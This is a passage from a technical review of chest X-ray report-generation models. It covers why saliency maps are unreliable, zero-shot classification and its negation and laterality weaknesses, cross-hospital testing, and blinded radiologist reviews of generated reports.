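Saliency maps from classifiers have similar problems. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared them with outlines of pneumothorax, using the area under the precision–recall curve. The best saliency method scored 0.224, while a network trained to outline pneumothorax scored 0.404. A single fixed map, made by averaging all the training and validation outlines, scored 0.142. This was as good as or better than most of the saliency methods, even though the map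 uses nothing from the patient's film.

Chapagai and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with radiologists on 520 findings from CheXpert. The brightest point on the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point of each finding placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

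Some evidence supports saliency maps. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) tested maps against eye-tracking data from five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. But radiologists also look at normal areas, so a map that resembles their gaze does not necessarily mark the disease.

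Developers can train attention maps to look plausible. In *Eyes on the Image*, Riju, Anwar and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier's map to match radiologists' gaze, and the classifier's F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.631. Such training, like anatomy-guided attention, may improve a model, but a plausible map is then weaker evidence that the model found the disease, because its plausibility comes partly from the training.

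### Whether maps mark what drives the answer

An attention map could match a radiologist's outline and still have little to do with the model's answer. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested both the match and the connection to the answer, using yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The main model was the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, in its original form and two fine-tuned versions.

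On 637 PadChest cases, the original model's attention overlapped less with the radiologist's box (0.037) than with control boxes placed elsewhere (0.042 to 0.052). On 643 CheXlocalize cases, none of the vision-language models placed more than 22% of a map's weight inside the radiologist's outline. The best raw attention map had 21.4% of its weight there, compared with about 15% when outlines were shuffled between cases. One ordinary classifier in the study reached only 20.9%, so the low share alone doesn't show that attention maps are worse than Grad-CAM.

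Occlusion tests provide stronger evidence. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of 256 image patches in turn and measured how far the model's preference for its answer fell. The rank correlation between a patch's attention weight and this fall was −0.098 for the original MedGemma and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL. On a second dataset, it was +0.061 for MedGemma. These correlations are close to zero, so a patch's brightness on an attention map barely predicts whether covering it would change the answer. If attention marked the evidence, the patches with the most weight would have caused the largest falls.

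Covering one small patch may have little effect when disease extends over several, which could make the measured correlation weaker than the true one but is unlikely to explain the negative correlations. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had hardly any influence for its attention map to explain.

Maps are also poor at exposing mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues measured how much of each classifier's saliency map fell within the chest, relative to the chest's share of the image, and checked whether this measure separated correct positive calls from false alarms at three sites. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the convolutional network's maps did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.484. The distance between the model's score and its decision threshold did better, at 0.646. Adding the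 map to an error detector that already used the model's confidence never raised the AUC by more than about 0.01.

Using the attention map made error detection worse at the Vietnamese site. More concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Vietnam. A rule such as "distrust diffuse maps" could therefore help at one hospital and mislead at another.

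### Findings that never reach the report

Whether a map exists at all depends on how the report leaves the finding out. For an atelectasis at the left base, the possibilities are:

| What the report contains | Available map | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the left base | None | None |
| "No atelectasis" | For "atelectasis" | Very little, since weight on the base doesn't make the denial right |
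| "The lungs are clear" | For "lungs" and "clear" | Very little, for the same reason |
| "Right basal atelectasis" | For "right" and "atelectasis" | A peak at the left base is a reason to recheck the side |

There is a way to get a map for a missing sentence if the hospital can run the model itself or the vendor provides token probabilities and attention weights. As in training, the tester feeds the model a fixed sentence, here the one it left out, and reads off the probability of each token:

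1. Keep the image and the report up to the point where the finding belongs. Remove any sentence that denies it, because a contradiction would make the new sentence unlikely on any film.
2. Add "There is left basilar atelectasis." and run the model over the text without letting it choose the words.
3. Multiply the probabilities of the added tokens to get the probability of the sentence, and save the attention map for "atelectasis".
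4. Repeat with the same text and films on which the panel found both bases clear.

Step 4 is essential because any long sentence has a low probability. The useful quantity is the ratio

p(sentence | this film, text so far) / p(sentence | clear film, text so far)

Suppose the sentence reporting atelectasis has a probability of 0.004 on the patient's film and typically 0.0002 on clear films. The ratio is 20, so something in the patient's film made the sentence more likely, but not enough for the model to write it. This points to the way the generator chooses its words. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the film gave the model no usable evidence of atelectasis, which points to the image encoder or its training. A high ratio could also come from a shortcut, such as the model responding to an effusion on the same film.

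The map from this procedure is harder to use than the probability. If the model's attention follows the text, the word "left" may be enough to shift attention to the left lung, whether or not there is disease there. If the attention behaves like GLoRIA's, the map will look much the same for any sentence. The map is informative only if it differs clearly from the maps for films without disease.

None of the studies discussed here has validated this workaround for omissions in reports. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tests visual explanations only on questions the model answered correctly and leaves wrong answers and full reports to future research.

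The closest evidence comes from the classifiers of Chapagai and colleagues, which have a score and a map for every finding they miss. The convolutional network's map was more concentrated on the chest for the missed finding than for the correct negative in 65% to 78% of pairs, depending on the site. But the score's closeness to the threshold already identified these near misses, separating missed findings from correct negatives with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.84. Adding the map to a detector calibrated at the training hospital raised the AUC by less than 0.01. Recalibrating with local labels produced gains of 0.02 to 0.05 in some cases. If report generators behave similarly, the probability of the missing sentence is worth checking first, and the map will add little.

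Validation would not be difficult. A hospital could take films with findings that its panel saw without CT but the generator omitted, add matched films without those findings, and measure how well the probability ratio separates the two groups. It could then check whether the map improves on that.

### Using a map in a review

A map can raise doubts about a finding that the report does mention. If the map for "pneumonia" peaks over a pacemaker, a side marker or the corner of the film, the generator may be relying on that feature instead of signs of disease. The reviewer can test this by covering the area and running the generator again. A peak over the lung opposite the one named in the report is a reason to look at the film again. Developers can also use maps to find such patterns across many cases, as long as they choose the cases before seeing the maps.

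A map that highlights the expected area should not raise a reviewer's confidence in the report, and the lack of a bright spot should not count as evidence that an area is normal. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. It is safest for the radiologist to read the film first, then the generated report, and to open the map only to investigate a disagreement between the report and their own reading.

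## Zero-shot transfer as a test of unseen findings and unseen hospitals

Zero-shot transfer has two meanings in this field. In zero-shot classification, a model checks an X-ray for a finding that had no labels in its training data. This tests how well the model reads the image without requiring it to write a report, so it can help explain why a generator left a finding out. In a cross-dataset test, a trained report generator runs on X-rays from a hospital whose data it never received. This gives an idea of how close the generator's score at another hospital will be to its published score.

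### Comparing an X-ray with a sentence

A zero-shot classifier has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn an X-ray and a sentence into vectors of the same length. Training brings the vectors of matching images and sentences close together, so their cosine similarity measures how well a sentence fits a film. To check for a finding, the tester writes one sentence that affirms it and one that denies it. The software then converts the two similarities into a probability:

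p(present) = exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ))

Here s₊ is the film's similarity to the affirming sentence and s₋ its similarity to the denial. The temperature, τ, sets how much a small difference counts. Suppose a film has a similarity of 0.30 to "left basilar atelectasis" and 0.27 to "no left basilar atelectasis". The probability is 61% at a temperature of 0.07 and 95% at 0.01. The result is useful for ranking films, but because it depends on the temperature, it can't be read as the chance that this patient has atelectasis. Turning it into a yes or no requires a threshold, which has to be set using some labeled films.

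### From ConVIRT to SentZero

The method goes back to ConVIRT, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*. They trained it on about 217,000 pairs of images and reports from MIMIC-CXR. Given a batch of N pairs, the model has to pick out the text that belongs to each image:

loss for image i = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)], summed over j = 1 to N

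where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and text j. A matching loss makes the model pick the image that belongs to each text. Nobody has to label the films, because the reports show what is on them. To classify disease, however, the ConVIRT team still trained a classifier on labeled films.

CheXzero dropped that step. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, trained it on MIMIC-CXR and compared each film with pairs of phrases such as "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis". On 500 images from Stanford, its average AUC for five common findings was 0.889, only 0.042 below the best model trained on labels. Atelectasis had the lowest AUC, at 0.816, and was the only finding on which CheXzero's F1 was significantly lower than that of three radiologists (0.646 against 0.692).

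The ConVIRT loss has a flaw that matters for chest X-rays because their reports constantly repeat the same sentences. If two patients in a batch both have clear lungs, training pushes the first patient's image away from the second patient's "The lungs are clear", even though it is true of both. *Concept-Guided Noisy Negative Suppression for Zero-Shot Classification and Grounding* (Lian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes CoNNs, which relabels or removes such pairs. SentZero (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pairs but adds a loss that pulls the best-matching fifth of the image patches toward the shared sentence.

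The average AUCs that Yoon and colleagues list show steady progress, except on CheXpert.

| Model | IU X-ray | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedKLIP (2023) | 0.759 | 0.726 | 0.629 | 0.879 |
| KAD (2023) | 0.807 | 0.789 | 0.750 | 0.905 |
| CARZero (2024) | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.923 |
| CoNNs (2026) | 0.871 | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.920 |
| SentZero (2026) | 0.889 | 0.839 | 0.861 | 0.904 |

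### Common, rare and new findings

The PadChest column is the most relevant to rare disease because most of its 192 labels are uncommon. The rise from 0.629 to 0.861 suggests that newer models recognize uncommon findings much better. SentZero's new training methods explain little of this rise, since a version without any of them already scored 0.859. The stronger image encoder and cleaner training sentences are more likely reasons.

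An average over many findings can also hide complete failures, and the SentZero results don't separate common findings from rare ones. CheXzero's results list each finding individually. Among 57 PadChest findings with more than 50 cases each, its AUC was at least 0.900 for six and below 0.700 for 19. It scored 0.958 for effusion and 0.798 for atelectasis, but only 0.651 for lung lesions. A hospital that is concerned about a particular rare finding needs the result for that finding.

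Most of these findings are also "unseen" only in the sense that the model had no labels for them. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of reports that may well have mentioned them. Tiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't be expected to recognize a disease that the reports never mention.

COVID-19 is a stricter test for models trained on MIMIC-CXR, whose images date from 2011 to 2016, before the disease appeared. When Luo and colleagues compared seven models, CARZero did best on both COVID-19 and familiar findings. MedKLIP did worse than KAD on familiar disease but better on COVID-19, which Luo and colleagues attribute to more detailed prompts. For a disease that is missing from the training reports, describing its appearance probably works better than naming it.

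### Negation, wording and sides

The probability formula relies on the model handling denials correctly, and several models don't. In *Bi-MCQ*, Kim and Lee (2026) scored films with the affirming sentence alone, with the denial alone, and with both. On ChestX-ray14, CARZero's AUC was 0.811 with "There is" before the disease name and 0.429 with "There is no". KAD's were 0.788 and 0.242. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the denial usually fitted films with the disease better than films without it, so KAD was evidently matching the disease name regardless of the "no".

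For such a model, the standard formula can perform worse than the affirming sentence alone. If atelectasis raises both similarities in the example above, their difference and the resulting probability hardly change. KAD's AUC fell to 0.602 when Kim and Lee combined the two sentences.

In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) found the same weakness in CheXagent, another chest X-ray model. The model often retrieved films with an effusion when the prompt asked for films without one. Their test set had only 70 images.

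Training can largely correct how models handle sentences that deny a finding. Kim and Lee trained models to choose between a sentence affirming a finding and one denying it for the same film, and CARZero's AUC using only the denial rose from 0.429 to 0.836. But MedKLIP's AUC on PadChest stayed at chance level (0.490). The training uses labeled films, so the result is no longer purely zero-shot.

An easier option is to avoid the word "no". *ELIXR* (2023) uses "plate atelectasis" and "subsegmental atelectasis" as positive prompts, and includes "lungs are clear" and "normal study" among the negative prompts. The drawback is that a film with an effusion but no atelectasis fits neither set.

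Small changes in a prompt's phrasing can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Xplainer* (2023), AUC was 0.587 with a basic prompt, 0.770 with a contrasting pair, and 0.849 when the prompts described observations in the style of a report. A model may also fail on "atelectasis" if its training reports mostly described the condition in other words. *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision--Language Processing* (2022) reports that a text encoder built for radiology made results less sensitive to phrasing. It is safest to average over many phrasings, as *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* (2026) does with 12 to 17 per class. The tester should choose the phrasings before seeing any results, since trying different ones until one works would inflate the score.

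These models may also confuse left and right because of how developers train them. The ConVIRT team mirrored films at random during training without changing the sentences, so the word "left" was sometimes paired with disease that appeared on the right. Kim and Lee also mirrored films at random. SentZero trains on extra sentences that shorten "right effusion" to "effusion", although it keeps the original sentences as well. These choices probably weaken the models' grasp of laterality, but none of the three studies measured it.

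In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026), one small model could tell which two objects were in an artificial image but not which was on the left. A tester can check a chest X-ray model for the same problem by taking films with atelectasis at one base only and comparing each film's similarity to "left basilar atelectasis" with its similarity to "right basilar atelectasis". If the correct side scores higher only half the time, the model is doing no better than chance.

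### Telling a vision fault from a writing fault

A generator can omit a finding because its image encoder lost the evidence or because its language model didn't put the finding into words. The first problem calls for higher resolution or a better encoder, and the second for a separate classifier, a lower reporting threshold or training on clinical scores.

To find out which it is, a tester can score films with the generator's own image encoder:

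1. Collect films on which the panel saw the finding without CT but the generator omitted it.
2. Add films without the finding, matched for view and for other disease such as effusions.
3. Score every film for the finding and see how well the scores separate the two groups.

If the scores separate the groups, the encoder captured the finding and the error arose in the writing stage. If they don't, the vision stage is the more likely cause. The first group should contain only cases where the generator omitted the finding, because cases it reported would raise the encoder's measured performance without explaining any omission.

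Suppose a generator omitted left basal atelectasis from its reports on 40 films, and the tester sets a threshold that 90% of films without atelectasis score below. By chance alone, about four of the 40 films would score above it. If 28 do, most of these omissions are writing faults.

Poor separation is weaker evidence than good separation, because the zero-shot method may have failed due to a badly chosen phrase or a negation such as "no". Before concluding that the image encoder is at fault, the tester should train a small classifier on its output using labeled films. This is also the only option when the image encoder has no matching text encoder, as with RAD-DINO, which learned from images alone. Using a separate model such as SentZero can show that the film contains enough evidence, but not that the report generator's encoder kept it.

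Quigley, Cha and colleagues (2023) came close to this diagnosis in *Bidirectional Captioning for Clinically Accurate and Interpretable Models*. Their generator, RadTex, first wrote reports unaided. They then trained a classifier on the same image encoder and had the language model begin a sentence with each finding that the classifier detected. The results on MIMIC-CXR were:

| Finding | Sensitivity, unaided | Sensitivity, prompted | Precision, unaided | Precision, prompted |
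|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.423 | 0.729 | 0.347 | 0.394 |
| Consolidation | 0.152 | 0.514 | 0.151 | 0.188 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.579 | 0.761 | 0.543 | 0.636 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.275 | 0.901 | 0.154 | 0.065 |

Sensitivity and precision both rose for atelectasis, consolidation and effusion. A looser threshold alone would normally raise sensitivity but lower precision, so the encoder must have held evidence that the language model wasn't using. The pneumothorax result is much less impressive, since more than nine in ten prompted reports of pneumothorax were wrong. Sensitivity for fractures fell from 0.069 to 0.006, probably because fractures weren't among the nine observations the classifier covered, so it never prompted for them.

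RadTex is a small, old model, and the answer can differ between systems. In ARIVE, the generator that writes notes before its report, most omissions seemed to happen before the writing began.

### A worked case: GPT-4V

The clearest example of separating the two faults is now history, because it concerns OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet*, tested GPT-4o and an earlier GPT-4 model on 800 studies from MIMIC-CXR, IU X-ray and CheXpert Plus. They ran three experiments, with these macro F1 scores for GPT-4o on MIMIC-CXR:

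| Experiment | What the model received | What it had to produce | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | X-ray | Report | 0.134 to 0.273 |
| Image reasoning | X-ray | List of conditions | 0.161 |
| Writing from given findings | Correct list of conditions | Report | 0.879 |

Jiang and colleagues tried five sets of instructions for direct generation. Adding the indication helped most, raising the score from 0.134 to 0.273. Some of that gain may have come from clues in the text, because the indication often names the suspected disease. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped much less. The best specialized model of the time scored 0.473.

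GPT-4o did not have to write a report in the image reasoning experiment, but its score stayed low. Jiang and colleagues then grouped the films by their true condition and checked whether GPT-4o's labels differed between groups. They used a chi-squared test, which measures how far the label counts differ from those expected if all the groups were alike. The statistic was 1,770 (p < 0.0001) for the radiologists' labels and 66 (p = 1.00) for GPT-4o's, so the model seemed to assign much the same labels whatever the film showed.

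Any response the model had to the image was far too weak to be useful, but Jiang and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that it could not interpret chest X-rays meaningfully. The labels did vary with the true condition in five of 12 separate comparisons, and one film could belong to several groups, which makes the groups look more alike.

When GPT-4o received the correct findings, its F1 on the impression section rose from 0.123 to 0.879, so most of its failure came from misreading the images. It still wrote worse impressions than Llama-2, a small language model the researchers had fine-tuned on radiology reports, which scored 0.923. Two radiologists reviewed 50 cases and judged all 50 original impressions usable, compared with 46 from Llama-2 and 36 from the earlier GPT-4 model, both of which were given the correct findings.

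Llama-2's advantage came partly from guessing. Its input listed an opacity and atelectasis without a location, but it wrote "Increased retrocardiac opacity likely reflects atelectasis," and the radiologists gave that report full marks. On the researchers' measure of statements that can't be inferred from the input, Llama-2 scored 0.710 and GPT-4o 0.427. A fluent writing stage can hide the fact that the input lacks location information.

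General-purpose models have since caught up a good deal. By radiologists' counts, GPT-5 made fewer significant omissions than the specialized model MedVersa, and Qwen3.5 covered about as many observations as ARIVE but included many more unsupported ones. The newer models also differ greatly. In image swap tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, Gemma-4-26B clearly used the image, while Mistral-Small-4-119B barely did.

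None of these comparisons separates a model's ability to detect findings from its ability to report them in writing, and none includes a general-purpose model released in the second half of 2026. A hospital considering such a model can repeat the three experiments on its own test set. It can use the panel's findings as the correct list, including side and zone so the model doesn't have to guess them.

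### Running a generator at an unseen hospital

The most common cross-dataset test trains a generator on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, and runs it on IU X-ray, from Indiana. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* gives results for a system called RG-MVR on 3,858 MIMIC-CXR test samples and 4,168 IU X-ray records:

| Score | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|
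| BLEU-4 | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.276 | 0.322 |
| CheXbert precision | 0.508 | 0.209 |
| CheXbert sensitivity | 0.518 | 0.212 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.483 | 0.202 |

The wording scores stayed about the same or improved, while all three scores for findings fell by more than half. F1 fell similarly for an older generator, PromptMRG, from 0.476 to 0.211. On IU X-ray, RG-MVR had the best BLEU scores of the models compared, but PromptMRG and another generator, REVTAF, both had a higher F1. Choosing by BLEU would therefore have meant picking a model that matched fewer findings than the other two.

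IU X-ray inflates wording scores because its reports describe far fewer significant findings than those in MIMIC-CXR, so stock normal sentences match most of their text. Suppose a generator's wording score averages 0.16 on normal studies and 0.08 on abnormal ones. At the hospital where it was trained, 30% of studies are normal, so the overall average is 0.104. At a new hospital, its score on abnormal studies halves to 0.04, but 70% of studies are normal. The overall average rises to 0.124, even though the generator is much worse at describing disease there.

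The mix of patients can distort F1 in the opposite direction. A generator with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% has an F1 of 0.62 for a finding that 30% of patients have, but only 0.41 for one that 5% have, because false alarms make up more of its positive reports. Some of RG-MVR's drop in F1 may therefore be due to the patients being healthier.

Sensitivity shouldn't depend on how common a finding is, so its fall from 0.518 to 0.212 looks more serious. However, if software averages sensitivity over studies and counts each study with no finding to detect as zero, a mostly normal dataset will lower the average even if the model detects findings just as well. Pooled sensitivity for each finding avoids this problem and is the better figure to ask a vendor for.

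The RG-MVR team also ran a small test on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China, nearly all of them abnormal. F1 was only 0.071 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.155). In an exploratory review, clinicians recorded a missed major finding in 15 of the 22 cases. So few cases from one hospital can't give reliable estimates, but with so few normal studies in the set, correct reports on easy normal cases could do little to mask the generator's misses.

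When the researchers supplied the correct findings, taken from the original reports, F1 rose to 0.462. Detecting disease at the new hospital was evidently a large part of the problem. But 0.462 is still poor, so the writing stage was losing findings too.

A good AUC at several hospitals does not rule out a sharp drop in sensitivity at one of them. CheXzero was trained only on Boston films, and its AUC for atelectasis was similar at Stanford (0.816) and in Spain (0.798). But AUC measures only how well a model ranks films, so if all the scores shift downward at a new hospital, AUC can stay the same while far fewer films pass the threshold. Resetting the threshold can correct for this, but report generators usually don't have one that the hospital can reset.

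Testing on one outside dataset is also not enough, because model rankings varied so much between sites in the ReXrank Challenge. The most useful cross-dataset result is sensitivity for each finding, measured on abnormal studies at several hospitals, including at least one with a share of bedside films similar to the buyer's.

The outside test images must be new to every part of the system. Yoon and colleagues checked this against the training data of both SentZero and the RAD-DINO encoder it builds on.

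## Radiologists judging and editing generated reports

Even if a report generator detects disease well at a new hospital, it still has to write reports that a radiologist would sign, and the radiologist still has to notice any findings the draft leaves out. Researchers usually study these separately. In a draft review, radiologists grade generated reports against the images. In an assisted-reading study, radiologists write final reports starting from generated drafts, and other radiologists grade the results. A generator can do well in a draft review and still cause harm if radiologists search the image less carefully once they have a draft.

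### Setting up a blinded review

A study by Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic is a good model for a hospital's own draft review. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, tested MAIRA-X, a successor to MAIRA-2 trained on Mayo Clinic data. Nine radiologists reviewed the generated and original reports for 600 patients. The review worked like this:

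1. The reviewer saw the X-ray, any earlier X-ray and one report, split into sentences. Nobody told the reviewer whether a radiologist or MAIRA-X had written it.
2. The reviewer fixed errors by changing or deleting a sentence, or by adding a sentence for something the report had left out. Changes of style were not allowed.
3. The reviewer rated each error as critical or clinically insignificant. A critical error is one that the treating doctor would need to know about and that could affect safety or care, such as a missed large effusion.
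4. The reviewer gave the whole report a score of 1 (critical error), 2 (only insignificant errors) or 3 (acceptable as it stands).
5. Two senior radiologists and one resident reviewed each report independently.

Studies need to mix the original reports in with the generated ones, because reviewers find fault with both. The Mayo Clinic reviewers wanted changes to 20.6% of the MAIRA-X reports and 15.5% of the originals. Without the figure for the originals, a reader could easily take the whole 20.6% as a sign of poor performance by MAIRA-X.

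Blinding only works if generated reports and radiologists' reports look alike. In the study by Lim and colleagues, MedGemma's reports were so much longer than the radiologists' that a grader could often have guessed the source. A hospital can put both kinds into one template, check that this hasn't changed any findings, and ask reviewers at the end to guess who wrote each report. It should also avoid showing a reviewer both reports for the same patient within a few weeks, since the first could reveal a finding that the second leaves out.

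The Mayo Clinic protocol needs one change to measure missed diagnoses. Sharma and colleagues count an omission only when a whole sentence is missing. If a report says "No pleural effusion" and there is one, the reviewer corrects an existing sentence, so the mistake counts as a sentence error rather than an omission. A local review should record unmentioned findings, denied findings, wrong sides or levels, and false findings separately.

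### What the Mayo Clinic reviewers found

| Result | Original reports | MAIRA-X reports |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| At least one missing sentence | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one faulty sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| No changes needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |

The paper emphasizes how close MAIRA-X reports come to the originals, and they are close by the standards of earlier generators. It cites an 18% rate of critical errors for Flamingo-CXR, an older system, though on different data. Most of the remaining gap is in omissions. MAIRA-X reports lacked a needed sentence 4.7 percentage points more often than the originals, while the difference for faulty sentences was 1.3 points. Since wrongly denied findings count as faulty sentences, the true rate of omissions is higher than 12.7%.

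The errors reviewers flagged in both kinds of report most often concerned atelectasis (15% of the total), followed by pleural effusion (12%) and enlarged heart (10%). A language model sorted the errors into these types, so the shares are approximate.

The percentages in the table appear, from their confidence intervals, to be shares of individual reviews, with three reviews per report. The share of reports in which at least one reviewer found something missing is probably considerably higher.

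MAIRA-X also had an advantage because its developers had trained it on about 2.1 million Mayo Clinic studies, and all 600 test cases came from the Mayo Clinic's campus in Rochester, Minnesota. Half of the cases roughly matched the mix expected in clinical use, and the other half all had at least one line or tube, with rare and misplaced ones overrepresented. The results are good evidence for using MAIRA-X at the Mayo Clinic but much weaker evidence for using it anywhere else, especially since MAIRA-2 did poorly on Mayo Clinic data despite training on public datasets from several institutions.

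### When reviewers disagree

The reviewers often disagreed about what was wrong. Their agreement on the three-point score, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.44 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Of the 671 sentences or omissions flagged, 82% were flagged by only one of the three reviewers.

One original report, written by a radiologist, described a moderate left pneumothorax. One reviewer added that the heart's outline was flattened, which raised the possibility of a tension pneumothorax, and called the omission critical. The other two accepted the report unchanged. Another original report said there was no focal consolidation. One reviewer added an opacity in the inner part of the right lower lung, another added one behind the heart, and the third changed nothing. Sharma and colleagues list this as two reviewers agreeing on a critical error, although the two described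 it differently.

The reviewers may have disagreed this much because each missed many real errors, or because many of the flagged errors are matters of opinion. If every flagged error were real and equally noticeable, the 82% figure would mean that each reviewer noticed only about one error in six, and that all three missed many of the same errors. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Counting every flag therefore inflates the error rate with personal preferences, while counting only errors that at least two reviewers flagged discards subtle findings that only one saw.

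A second look at the disputed cases is better than either rule. At the Mayo Clinic, the three most senior radiologists reviewed again every case that anyone had marked as critical and decided by majority. The critical error rate fell to 3.1% for MAIRA-X and 1.2% for the original reports. This kind of review can lower the count of critical errors but can't add errors that everyone missed.

Sharma and colleagues expect that a majority vote would leave the comparison between MAIRA-X and the originals roughly unchanged. That seems right for the absolute gap in critical errors, which stayed just under two percentage points, but the ratio of MAIRA-X's rate to the originals' rose from about 1.5 to more than 2.5. The relative gap also widens for flagged sentences of all kinds. Reviewers flagged 369 sentences in MAIRA-X reports and 302 in the originals, but more than one reviewer flagged the same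 sentence in 74 and 44 cases, respectively. Errors flagged by more than one reviewer seem to be more concentrated in the generated reports.

Percentage agreement is a poor way to report any of this when critical errors are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 5% of reports at random will agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always because neither flagged anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

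If the two reviewers agreed on 94% of reports, kappa would be (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, which is modest agreement despite the high percentage.

### Other reader studies

Two 2025 studies in the journal *Radiology* each had radiologists judge reports from a Korean model. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025) had four radiologists rate reports written by the model, by radiologists and by GPT-4V for 2,145 X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, Hwang and colleagues had seven thoracic radiologists judge reports from KARA-CXR, made by Soombit.ai. Both models were trained on about 8.8 million reports from 42 hospitals, so they appear to be the same model or close relatives. Soombit.ai also makes AIRead, which had the fewest serious misses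 in the study by Lim and colleagues. The good results for Korean generators therefore come largely from one family of products.

All three teams recorded how often a reviewer would accept a report without any changes:

| Study | Generated reports | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 79.4% | 84.5% |
| Hong and colleagues | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 66.8% | 75.7% |

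Only results in the same row can be compared, because the patients, reviewers and question wording differed between rows.

When Hwang's reviewers also counted reports that needed only minor revision as acceptable, generated and original reports did almost equally well, at 88.4% and 89.2%. A vendor could quote that result accurately and leave out the nine-point gap under the stricter standard. According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), the comparison with radiologists' reports covered settings outside intensive care, so it doesn't show how the two compare on the bedside films where omissions may be most dangerous.

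Acceptability ratings also combine misses with false alarms. Hwang and colleagues found that the generated reports identified 81.2% of X-rays with an abnormality that needed attention, compared with 59.4% for the original reports. Specificity was 81.0% for the generated reports and 93.6% for the originals. If 300 of 1,000 patients had such an abnormality, the generator would miss about 56 of them and raise about 133 false alarms, while the radiologists would miss about 122 and raise about 45. The generated reports look better than the originals to a reader worried mainly about missed disease, even though reviewers accepted fewer of them. Most of the radiologists surveyed still didn't consider generated reports reliable enough to replace their own reports.

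Hong's team found a smaller difference in misses, in the other direction. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review by Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), gives the figures. Four radiologists rated generated reports and radiologists' reports for the same 2,145 X-rays, giving 8,580 ratings of each type. They recorded a missed finding in 1,584 ratings of generated reports (18.5%) and 1,527 ratings of radiologists' reports (17.8%). They recorded false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. Because each X-ray was rated four times, the ratings hold less information than 8,580 separate cases would. Even if they were treated as separate cases, the difference in misses would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance.

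The same model detected 181 of 190 pneumothoraces (95.3%) and 138 of 149 cases of air under the skin (92.6%). A model can therefore be highly sensitive for a few critical findings and still have a missed finding in nearly one rating in five. Preference rankings are a poor substitute for counting missed findings, since reviewers still ranked the model's report best of the three in 60.0% of ratings. They were, however, slightly more willing to sign the radiologists' reports.

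Reviews of academic models are smaller, with more mixed results. CXRMate-2 is a 2026 generator by Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues. Radiologists found its reports acceptable in 45% of cases, according to PulseAugur's *CXRMate-2 model generates clinically acceptable chest X-ray reports*, a summary of the paper. For most findings they had no significant preference between its reports and the radiologists', but the radiologists' reports left out less. The pattern was the same at the Mayo Clinic.

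Omissions were also common in reports from a generator that compares each X-ray with an earlier one. In *CPVB-RG* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one radiologist assessed 135 cases and two others checked the assessments. The radiologists judged 60.7% of the reports fully correct and another 28.9% correct apart from minor omissions. The remaining reports, about one in ten, had more serious problems.

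In *TransXplainRRG*, Mondal, Pham and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that combines the X-ray with the patient's history, and they graded 100 of its reports by clinical risk. They call this evaluation preliminary, and 100 reports are too few to estimate the rate of dangerous misses precisely. If a review of that size found none, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If it found five, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%. A second step in TransXplainRRG can reduce the report to abnormal findings only, which makes it quicker to read, but the reader can no longer tell whether the generator called the left lung base clear or never mentioned it.

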